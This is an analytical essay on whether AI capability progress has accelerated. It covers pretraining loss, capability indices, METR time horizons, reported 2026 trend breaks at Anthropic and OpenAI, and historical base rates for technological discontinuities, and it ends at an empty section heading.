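When AI results exceeded forecasts in 2025 and 2026, progress may have sped up, or forecasters may have misjudged a steady trend. Distinguishing between the two requires measurements of general AI systems over many years. The oldest such measure for language models is perplexity.

### GPT-3 and perplexity

Developers start a language model with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. They call the result a base model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score one. Give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next, "chocolate". Do this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

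log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25 percent has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, which is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

GPT-3 attracted attention in 2020 because it could write passable articles and pick up a new task from a few examples. OpenAI reported a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old test made from newspaper text. GPT-2 had scored 35.8 fifteen months earlier, and a strong neural network had scored 78.4 in 2014. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.18 a year from 2014 to GPT-2, and at that rate GPT-3 was nearly two years ahead of trend. Measured in plain perplexity, it was only about four months ahead. The comparison is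 rough because the 2014 network had trained on the Penn Treebank's own training text and the GPT models hadn't, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a lead of anywhere near ten years.

Adjusting for inputs removes even this small lead. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. A few months earlier, Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues had described how loss falls as developers use more compute. The models in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper followed a rule of that kind:

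loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute, measured in units of 10^15 operations per second sustained for one day. GPT-3 used about 3,640 units. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for that much compute, and GPT-3's actual loss was very close.

The abilities users noticed improved less smoothly. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit sums right about half the time, while the full model almost always did. Even so, the blogger nostalgebraist called the GPT-3 paper disappointing because the model was essentially a bigger GPT-2. There is no well-known elicited forecast from before the release, so the surprise can't be measured in bits.

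### How a capability index works

Perplexity describes only the base model. Developers then train it further, increasingly by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and is trained to repeat whatever led to good results. RL can make a model far more useful without making it better at predicting text. Single benchmarks don't track progress well over long periods either, because early models get almost nothing right and later ones get almost everything right.

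A capability index joins many benchmarks into one scale. The usual method is item response theory, which testing specialists developed for comparing people who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index that it built from mathematics tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance, a model one unit better has 73 percent, and a model two units better has 88 percent. This is the Elo formula in different units, with questions as the opponents. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results.

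Epoch AI's index can compare two models that haven't taken the same test. If one benchmark was useful until 2024 and a harder one replaced it, the scores of models tested on both show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare GPT-3.5 with the models of 2026. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. An index point is meaningful only in comparisons between models.

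### The break of 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. That is an increase of about 90 percent in the yearly rate, though Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The April 2024 date for the bend is odd because it falls five months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, which Epoch AI counts as the first reasoning models. These models were trained with a lot of reinforcement learning and write out their reasoning at length before they answer. But a line with one bend can't represent a jump, so if the data contain one, the fitted bend will come too early. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of about 3 points in September would move the bend back to April.

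Scores appear to have jumped in late 2024. At the trend of 8 points a year, the best model in mid-September would have scored about 132, but o1-mini scored 136.6, which put it seven months ahead. The full o1 scored 142.7 in December, about thirteen months ahead. These leads are far below AI Impacts' standard of ten years, but that standard doesn't suit such a young series, because a ten-year jump would have been 80 points, four times the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

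In April 2026 Epoch AI tested the break more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data on each of four capability measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, a separate straight line for reasoning models did best. It started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several steadily steepening curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test can't establish an exact rate.

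WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, was the only one of the four measures whose results were best fitted by a single straight line. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their RL at such conditions. A break could also have escaped notice, because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are ideal for RL because a computer can check the answers. Their agreement is good evidence that progress sped up on this kind of work, but much weaker evidence that it did on tasks that can't be marked automatically.

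### Time horizons

One of those three measures was METR's time horizon, which has units that people can understand. METR timed software engineers on 228 tasks and then had AI systems attempt them. For each system it fits a curve in which the odds of success fall as tasks get longer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled human needs, and α and β are numbers fitted to the system's results. If α is 6 and β is 1, the chance is 50 percent when log₂(t) is 6, so the time horizon is 64 minutes. The same system would complete 73 percent of 32-minute tasks and 27 percent of 128-minute tasks.

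Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates for well-known systems. The last column, calculated from them, gives the doubling time since the row above.

| System | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

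In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling every seven months and noted that the pace might have risen in 2024, though only six systems supported this. A later update, *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months for systems from 2024 and 2025, which multiplies horizons by ten each year instead of 3.3. The doubling time therefore roughly halved around 2024, and the last two rows of the table show a similar pace up to February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models were improving rapidly and had become harder to measure.

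The human times behind the scale are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that typically about four people attempted each task, and that METR used an expert's figure for 29 percent of the tasks because the timings were missing or unusable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tested. If every horizon is off by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic graph shifts up or down but keeps its slope. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for such an error without more data.

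In October 2026, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian raised a deeper problem with METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Their model also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fit.

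Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the leading systems crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, when a small gain in ability could produce a large gain in horizon, so the old trend probably looks faster than it was. Horizons then grew even faster on the steeper part of the scale. If they are right, the underlying speed-up was bigger than the doubling times imply. This might be one reason Epoch AI found a speed-up of only 40 percent in time horizons, from October 2024, compared with 90 percent in the ECI.

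### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the autumn of 2026, METR researchers spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and whether AI was the cause.

METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before at well-specified tasks. It measured this with AECI, an internal version of the ECI that includes unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. A 1.3-fold increase would be modest, but a threefold increase would be larger than the industry's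 break in 2024.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

After the AECI graph came out, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew it in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*, and thought the data fitted a jump followed by a smaller slope change of 1.6 to 1.7 times. The jump came with Mythos, a new family of models larger than any Anthropic had built before. If the jump came mainly from size, it would be a one-off. Todd had considered this in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that Mythos cost about five times as much to use and might be about five times as large.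 A step like that brings forward gains that would have come later anyway. However, METR was confident that training compute hadn't been growing faster than before, and it rejected the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay also acknowledged that the whole pattern could be noise, since the error bars are very wide.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that its internal index had kept rising at a steady rate although AI was writing most of its production code, the technology site Decrypt reported in October 2026. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organizational effort. At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, named AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are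 hard to reconcile unless the situation changed within weeks or he was counting help that had kept progress on trend.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. It reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models back to GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. No major laboratory had shared such a series before.

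Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity itself rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent. At the old rate, the progress made in the nine months to November would have taken more than five years, so OpenAI was by then about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. Scaling laws like GPT-3's would have suggested a slowdown, because under them each tenfold increase in compute removes only about a tenth of the remaining loss.

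The size of the break is uncertain. Other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten times, and the bend is close to the end of a short series, where break tests are weakest. The old trend was also very flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. On a graph of only record scores, OpenAI would seem to have made one big advance in 2025, stood still for about a year and then improved quickly.

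The measurement itself has problems. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one makes fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and without a correction this would make the old trend too flat by hiding progress in the early years. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Because the sample consists of code, adding more code to the training mix could improve the score without making the model better at predicting other text. Raschka wanted the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI hasn't published those figures, so nobody outside the company can calculate an input-adjusted trend.

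### Why the capability indices didn't bend

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, has a break in early 2026, although one would expect a capability index to show a sudden large improvement in OpenAI's base models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, covers a METR research note of December 5 that proposes an explanation.

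METR's researchers suggest that a model's test scores depend on how good its base model is and how well it uses a long answer, for instance by working through a problem before giving a final answer. Both indices don't limit the length of a model's answers, so they reflect improvements of either kind, while log-perplexity reflects only improvements to the base model. A comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) supports this. The two models had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149.

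As an invented example, an index might have gained 3 points from better base models and 12 from better reasoning in 2025, then 10 and 5 in 2026. The total gain would be 15 points in both years, and only the loss curve would bend. METR offers this explanation as a hypothesis. Its weakness is that one source of progress has to slow down by about as much as the other speeds up, which would be a coincidence. Alternatively, the indices may be too noisy to show a break only a few months old.

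Anthropic released its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed OpenAI's data but argued that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. Large-scale RL had produced big gains on the ECI but hardly changed the loss. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was almost flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

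### Three explanations

There are two breaks to explain, then: Anthropic's on a capability index from late 2025, and OpenAI's in pretraining loss from early 2026.

Commenting on METR's study of Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger who had been unimpressed by GPT-3 argued that Anthropic sped up later than OpenAI. The ECI's 2024 break came from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and pulled ahead of the rest, so for a while OpenAI's record was also the industry's. Anthropic's models show no break that year but do show one in late 2025, also about twofold, which is visible in the ordinary ECI without any secret data. If each laboratory sped up once, the obvious cause is large-scale RL for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 break, because agents weren't good enough then.

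This explanation is simple and accounts for the timing well, but it doesn't explain the loss curves as well. By Kaplan's account, RL hardly affects pretraining loss, so if Anthropic's loss really did fall faster in 2026, something besides RL was improving. The slopes may also be a problem. nostalgebraist says progress isn't now four times as fast as the original trend, but dprkay read a slope of 29 points a year off METR's graph of AECI, nearly four times the ECI's 8 points a year before 2024. That counts against nostalgebraist's claim only if the two indices have the same scale, and they may not, since AECI is an internal version that includes unreleased models.

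OpenAI's break may have an ordinary explanation too. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. OpenAI could then have spent the following months catching up on model size, using computing power it already had. gw thinks any more exciting explanation has to be more convincing than this one, but doesn't insist that this is what happened.

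The numbers are compatible with gw's account. From late 2022 to November 2026, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by an average of a little under 0.05 a year. If its pretraining would normally have achieved that rate, the flat years were the anomaly and 2026 returned the company to its trend. This is only a consistency check, because a line drawn from the first point to the last will always make the last look normal. Anthropic's smoother curve also fits the account, since Anthropic had no such backlog.

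Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public training data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, so the same result took a twelfth of the compute, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times per year. At that pace, a two-year backlog of ordinary research would be equivalent to three and a half times as much compute, before counting any new hardware. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models.

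For Anthropic, METR favors a third explanation, that AI is speeding up AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, calculates the speedup this would require. She supposes that more training compute and better methods each normally contribute half of capability growth. If total progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. New methods in turn need researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to go nine times as fast (three squared).

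Cotra first puts the range at four to nine times, then raises it to perhaps ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when people make them faster. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which she takes as support. But anyone who finds a tenfold speed-up of research work implausible has a reason to doubt that AI caused the doubling. People are also poor judges of their own productivity, and some of the employees METR quoted gave hiring as a main factor. One preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

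The timing is also awkward for this account. Anthropic's faster progress dates from October 2025, and models take months to build, so AI from mid-2025 would have had to provide much of the early help. dprkay expected a fairly long delay between a better research assistant and better models. According to Cotra's summary, METR answers that several things may have started the acceleration, but AI is probably the main reason it has continued. METR's reasons for thinking this are redacted.

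The public evidence supports nostalgebraist's account of how Anthropic's acceleration began and gw's account of most of OpenAI's fall in loss. The published graphs can't settle whether AI research assistants have since become the main cause. METR's researchers have seen more than anyone else outside the company, so their judgment deserves weight. Google DeepMind's steady index is the best public counterevidence, since AI wrote most of the laboratory's code and it had still seen no overall speed-up by October.

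### Solved mathematics problems

A much larger break has appeared in AI systems' accomplishments. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* ranks open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were resolved. The most resolved in any earlier year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025.

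At most 31 problems were solved in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year, so the 32 solutions equal about 35 years of progress at the old rate. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a jump of more than 34 years, which AI Impacts would call moderate. Random variation can't explain the jump, because even the record pace of four a year would produce an average of two solutions in half a year. AI systems also did more than refute conjectures with single counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

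Still, a count of solutions has a built-in threshold, like the record for crossing the Atlantic by air. A model that finds nine tenths of a proof adds nothing to the count, so a slight improvement can add a whole problem. If many famous problems are about equally hard for AI, steady improvement could bring dozens of them within reach in the same few months. The ECI and the MCI are consistent with this, since neither showed a trend break in early 2026. More effort also went into solving these problems. The Fields medalists who protested in September objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark, and some of the 32 might have gone unsolved for longer if nobody had used so much computing power on them.

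## How often each has occurred

Jumps are fairly common in the history of technology, at least where researchers have looked for them. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a century or more. Many of these jumps came from patchy records, but 12 trends had a robust jump of more than a century.

Ten events caused all of these large, robust jumps. They include nuclear weapons, the *Great Eastern*, the first telegraph cable and the Paris Gun, a German First World War weapon. According to Grace, the gun's shells rose about 25 miles, compared with a previous record of about one mile. Four of the ten events come from three closely related series on the speed of crossing the Atlantic, so the 38 trends are less varied than they seem.

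AI Impacts also gives the frequency of large, robust jumps in several other ways:

| Large, robust jumps | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress | 14% | 38% |

These two rates imply very different chances of a jump in an AI trend. The Swedish chess ratings have one point a year from 1984 to 2018, and the method can test 33 of them because it needs two earlier points for each. The chance of a large, robust jump somewhere in the series would be about 37 percent at 1.4 percent per point, but only about 3 percent at 0.001 per year. The results differ so much because many of the older trends have decades or centuries between points. AI series can gain a point every few months, in which case the rate per point would exaggerate the chance of a jump even more.

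These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain a jump. It therefore calls its results a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends. But it followed some trends only briefly and may have missed jumps in them. Grace also found many jumps where she hadn't been looking for one, and concluded that they were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

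Another AI Impacts page describes jumps of more than about ten years as rare on "natural and desirable metrics". The types of trends that jumped help reconcile this with the figure of 20 trends out of 38. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in product features that are good to have but aren't the main point, such as the size of a ship. Six trends measured roughly how well a product did its job, and they had two jumps in total, both of less than a century. A Go program's playing strength seems to be this kind of measure. If so, 20 out of 38 is too high a starting estimate for AI, though six trends are too few to give a reliable replacement.

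Sharp slope changes were less common than jumps. Grace counted "at a glance" 15 of the 38 trends with sharp slope changes, and in 14 of those, at least one slope change coincided with a jump.

### Sempere's 50 technologies

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by Nuño Sempere, estimates how often discontinuities occur in technologies that weren't chosen for having them. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which gives a base rate of 24 percent. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust discontinuity. That would be four in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounds to about 10 percent.

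To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long each big discontinuity took to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology, whichever was later. Excluding printing, the average wait was 88 years, or roughly a 1 percent chance per year for a technology that has a big discontinuity at all. Multiplying by 10 percent, the assumed share of technologies that have one, gives 0.1 percent per year for any technology. This matches AI Impacts' average, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the 10 percent is a guess.

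Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his measurements are much weaker. He mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and used his judgment, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. In defense of the method, he argues that requiring good data would exclude real jumps that nobody measured.

A commenter on Sempere's post compared his list with AI Impacts' results. The two overlapped on eight technologies, seven of which Sempere had called plausibly big. AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three of those seven. Applying that share to all 12 technologies he had called plausibly big would give about five, close to the four implied by his guess of a third, though seven cases are weak evidence. The commenter's harder objection was that an entry like "robotics" covers many technologies, so most broad fields might contain a jump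 somewhere even if jumps are very rare. When Sempere checked, broad and narrow entries had the same 24 percent rate of big discontinuities, but broad entries had more medium-sized ones.

Another critic thought the exercise nearly useless because, with enough hindsight, someone can always find a variable that rose smoothly. He would ask instead whether the effects were abrupt for large groups that had to make decisions. That is a reasonable question about a technology's impact, but it is closer to asking who was surprised than whether a trend broke.

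For AI, Sempere raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump at some point to 30 percent, with perhaps a 2 percent chance each year if one is going to happen. He says he didn't arrive at this in a principled way. One of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, but several readers disputed this, and GPT-3's perplexity provides little evidence for it.

### Eleven AI metrics

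The table below has one row for each AI metric with a well-known advance. If a metric had several advances, the row gives the biggest jump. The second column gives forecasts elicited before the advance, about that advance or something close to it.

| Metric | Forecasts elicited? | Direction of surprise | Jump, in years | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings, 2008 | No | Unknown | 4 | No |
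| Speech recognition errors, 2011 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ImageNet errors, 2012 | No | Unknown | 3–6 | Yes |
| Go ranks, 2015 | No | Unknown (remarks were mixed) | 2½–6 | Yes |
| Translation scores, 2014–16 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Atari scores, 2017 | Yes, by one person | None | About 0 | Unknown |
| Protein structure scores, 2020 | Yes | Earlier than forecast | 2–4 | Yes, before 2018 |
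| Perplexity of GPT-3, 2020 | No | Unknown | Under 2 | Unknown |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2024 | No | Unknown | About 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2026 | No | Unknown | 4½, over nine months | Yes |
| Famous mathematics problems solved, 2026 | Yes | Earlier than forecast | 34 | Unknown |

The biggest gap is in the second column. Nobody elicited forecasts for eight of the eleven, so the number of expert surprises among them is unknown. Sorting the metrics by surprise and by jump gives these counts:

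| | Jump of ten years or more | Smaller jump or none | Jump unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier than forecast | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| As forecast | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No forecast elicited | 0 | 6 | 2 |

One metric out of the nine with a known jump reached ten years. An exact binomial interval shows how little that settles. It contains every underlying rate that could plausibly have produced the count, leaving out those that would give a result this high, or this low, less than 2.5 percent of the time. If p is the rate, the chance of at most one jump in nine is

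(1 − p)^9 + 9p(1 − p)^8

The chance of at most one jump in nine metrics falls to 2.5 percent when the underlying rate, p, is about 48 percent, which is the top of the interval. The chance of at least one jump, 1 − (1 − p)^9, falls to 2.5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, which is the bottom. Jumps of ten years could therefore be very rare in AI or occur in nearly half of all metrics. If we leave out the mathematics problems, because a count of solutions has a built-in threshold, none of the remaining eight metrics jumped, and the underlying rate could still be as high as 37 percent.

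The evidence on surprise is even weaker. Three metrics had elicited forecasts, and results beat the forecasts on two of them, which is compatible with any underlying rate of surprise from 9 to 99 percent.

Other forecasts, not included in the table, mostly concern tests that were too new to have a trend. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave less than a 10 percent chance to three of the four AI results, while experts did so for only one. With a 5 percent threshold, the counts fall to one for superforecasters and none for experts. The frequency of surprise therefore depends on whose forecasts are used and how improbable a result must be to count as a surprise.

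### Lowering the bar, or counting slope changes

Using a lower threshold of three years for a jump raises the count considerably. Chess, ImageNet and the mathematics problems then clearly qualify. The ranges for Go and protein structure extend both above and below the threshold, and OpenAI's loss qualifies only if a lead that built up over nine months counts as a jump.

| What counts as a break | Metrics with one | Plausible underlying rate |
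|---|---|---|
| Jump of ten years or more | 1 of 9 | 0.3–48% |
| Jump of three years or more, clear cases | 3 of 9 | 7–70% |
| The same, with borderline cases | 6 of 9 | 30–93% |
| Slope change | 5 of 6 | 36–99.6% |
| Jump of ten years or more, or slope change | 6 of 7 | 42–99.6% |

Even the clear cases aren't very secure. New computers may account for about half of the four-year jump in chess, so correcting for hardware would put it below the threshold.

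The same eleven metrics could be used to say that AI progress has nearly always been smooth, if only ten-year jumps count as breaks, or that it has nearly always broken its trend, if slope changes count too. The second claim is less certain than the count of 6 of 7 makes it seem, because that count leaves out four metrics with too little data to classify. If none of the four had a slope change, the count would be 6 of 11.

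Slope changes are also hard to detect in noisy data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) simulated a doubling in the rate of AI progress and measured how long the change took to detect from benchmark scores. Raising the noise from half its normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, on average. Recent breaks in noisy series are therefore likely to be missing from the count.

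None of the five slope changes in the table came with a ten-year jump, whereas 14 of the 15 in AI Impacts' historical sample did. This may be a real difference between AI and older technologies, but it could also arise because the ten-year threshold is much harder to meet in a young field.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broader review of AI results, concludes that general capabilities tend not to jump. It finds that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare, and that most supposedly emergent tasks showed gains of no more than 50 percentage points. But a 50-point gain could equal six months of progress or twenty years, depending on the earlier rate, so this evidence doesn't fill any of the gaps in the table.

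### Which cases get remembered

The interval assumes that the metrics are a random sample of independent cases, but they are neither random nor independent. Most are in the table because they are famous, and an advance often becomes famous by surprising people. Few people outside the field remember the quiet protein contest of 2016, which *AlphaFold @ CASP13* compares with the one the first AlphaFold entered. The arrival of deep networks in speech recognition drew even less outside attention. A list made from memory will therefore contain too many surprises and too few quiet changes of method.

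Fame can also distort the apparent link between surprise and jumps. Suppose that out of 100 advances, ten surprise experts and ten are jumps, with no connection between the two. On average, one advance will be both, nine will only be surprises, nine will only be jumps and 81 will be neither. If people remember only the first 19, one of the ten surprises will be a jump but all nine of the others will be, so surprise will seem to be evidence against a jump.

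The need for data biases the sample in another way. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues that a popular benchmark gives researchers a reason to publish each small gain, which puts more points on the curve and makes every step smaller. One commenter there agreed but doubted that such incentives would prevent a big jump when a much better method came along. If the idea is right, progress on the metrics in the sample is smoother than progress in AI as a whole, because researchers in unmeasured fields had less incentive to publish small gains.

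A better method would be to count every result in a large archive. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) partly does this, using Papers With Code, a public collection of benchmark scores. It describes three patterns in the best scores over time: steady growth, growth followed by a halt, and stagnation followed by a burst. Its example of steady growth is ImageNet, which has a slope change in the table above. Both descriptions can be correct if the steady growth refers to the years after 2012, so a count of bursts would depend on when each record begins. Benchmark archives also omit anything that nobody thought to test.

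### Is ten years a sensible bar?

On some AI metrics, a ten-year jump is impossible because even a perfect score would fall short of it. If AlexNet had labeled every photograph correctly in 2012, the ImageNet error would have fallen by 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress at the old rate. One year of progress was already expected, so the result would have been 9.75 years ahead of the trend. In protein structure, a perfect score in 2020 would have been less than five years ahead of the trend AlQuraishi had projected.

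Most benchmarks have a similar ceiling, and popular ones don't stay useful for long. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated, meaning they no longer separate the best models. Keeping the test questions private doesn't reliably prevent this. If models would exhaust a benchmark in four or five years at a steady pace, it can't show a jump equal to ten years of progress.

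Metrics without a ceiling have the opposite problem. If time horizons doubled every four months for ten years, they would double 30 times and grow by a factor of about a billion. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, AI systems would end up doing tasks that take a person more than a million years.

A reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a secret American project that had spent about $1 trillion on a single AI system when the largest known ones cost around $100 million. Spending on the largest systems had been growing so fast that this ten-thousandfold increase would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, too little for AI Impacts to count it as even a moderate jump.

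Three years therefore seems a more useful threshold for AI. At the Epoch Capabilities Index's rate before 2024, three years of progress equals 24 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. However, short trends, like the two data points before AlexNet, are seldom known well enough to measure a three-year lead.

A lower threshold makes more sense for series with at least ten years of earlier data. Only four of the eleven metrics have that much: chess, protein structure, the mathematics problems and Go, if one uses the longer record from computer-go.info. AlphaGo is about five years ahead of trend in that record, though some of the earlier programs ran on two-core laptops. Without correcting for hardware, chess, the mathematics problems and Go each had a jump of at least three years, and protein structure is borderline.

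## What each one tells us about future gains

People make different forecasts from the same history. Those who remember how often AI has surprised experts may expect abrupt gains, while those who have studied many graphs of technology may expect the current trend to continue. Others who have noticed a change in the rate of progress may project the newer rate forward and allow for another change.

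### Arguing from surprise

The argument that past surprises point to abrupt gains has three premises:

1. Experts have repeatedly given low probabilities to AI results that soon happened.
2. Results usually beat expert forecasts because progress was abrupt.
3. Whatever made progress abrupt in the past is still at work.

The record of expert error is thin because nobody collected forecasts for most of the famous results, and people's memories are unreliable. In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee Sedol. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, gave it a 65 percent chance the day before the first game, though he may have been thinking of another group. The win was a surprise of 2.3 bits by the figure he remembered, but only 0.6 bits by the recorded one. Defenders of the argument can instead cite Olympiad gold and the Millennium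 problems, for which low probabilities are on record. Those cases support the premise for tests and mathematics in the 2020s, but not for AI in workplaces, where several well-known forecasts predicted changes too early.

Inferring abrupt progress from surprise is harder to defend, because forecasters can be wrong year after year about a trend that never changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives two examples. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting that the growth of solar power would flatten. Both were surprised because the trends continued. Surprise is better evidence of a break when it comes from people who were following the data. Mohammed AlQuraishi had extended the protein-structure trend himself and AlphaFold 2 still shocked him, whereas the UN and energy forecasters had expected a bend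 from the start.

Even a real jump may not recur. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects fairly smooth progress, argued in a 2021 written debate with Yudkowsky that Go programs could improve so much because there had been very little investment in them before. A company can't make the same kind of jump in a field where its rivals already spend heavily. But reasoning models appeared in 2024 in perhaps the most crowded field in AI, and capability indices started rising faster at around the same time. Competition may make jumps smaller, but it evidently doesn't stop the rate of progress from changing.

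### How much a surprise is worth

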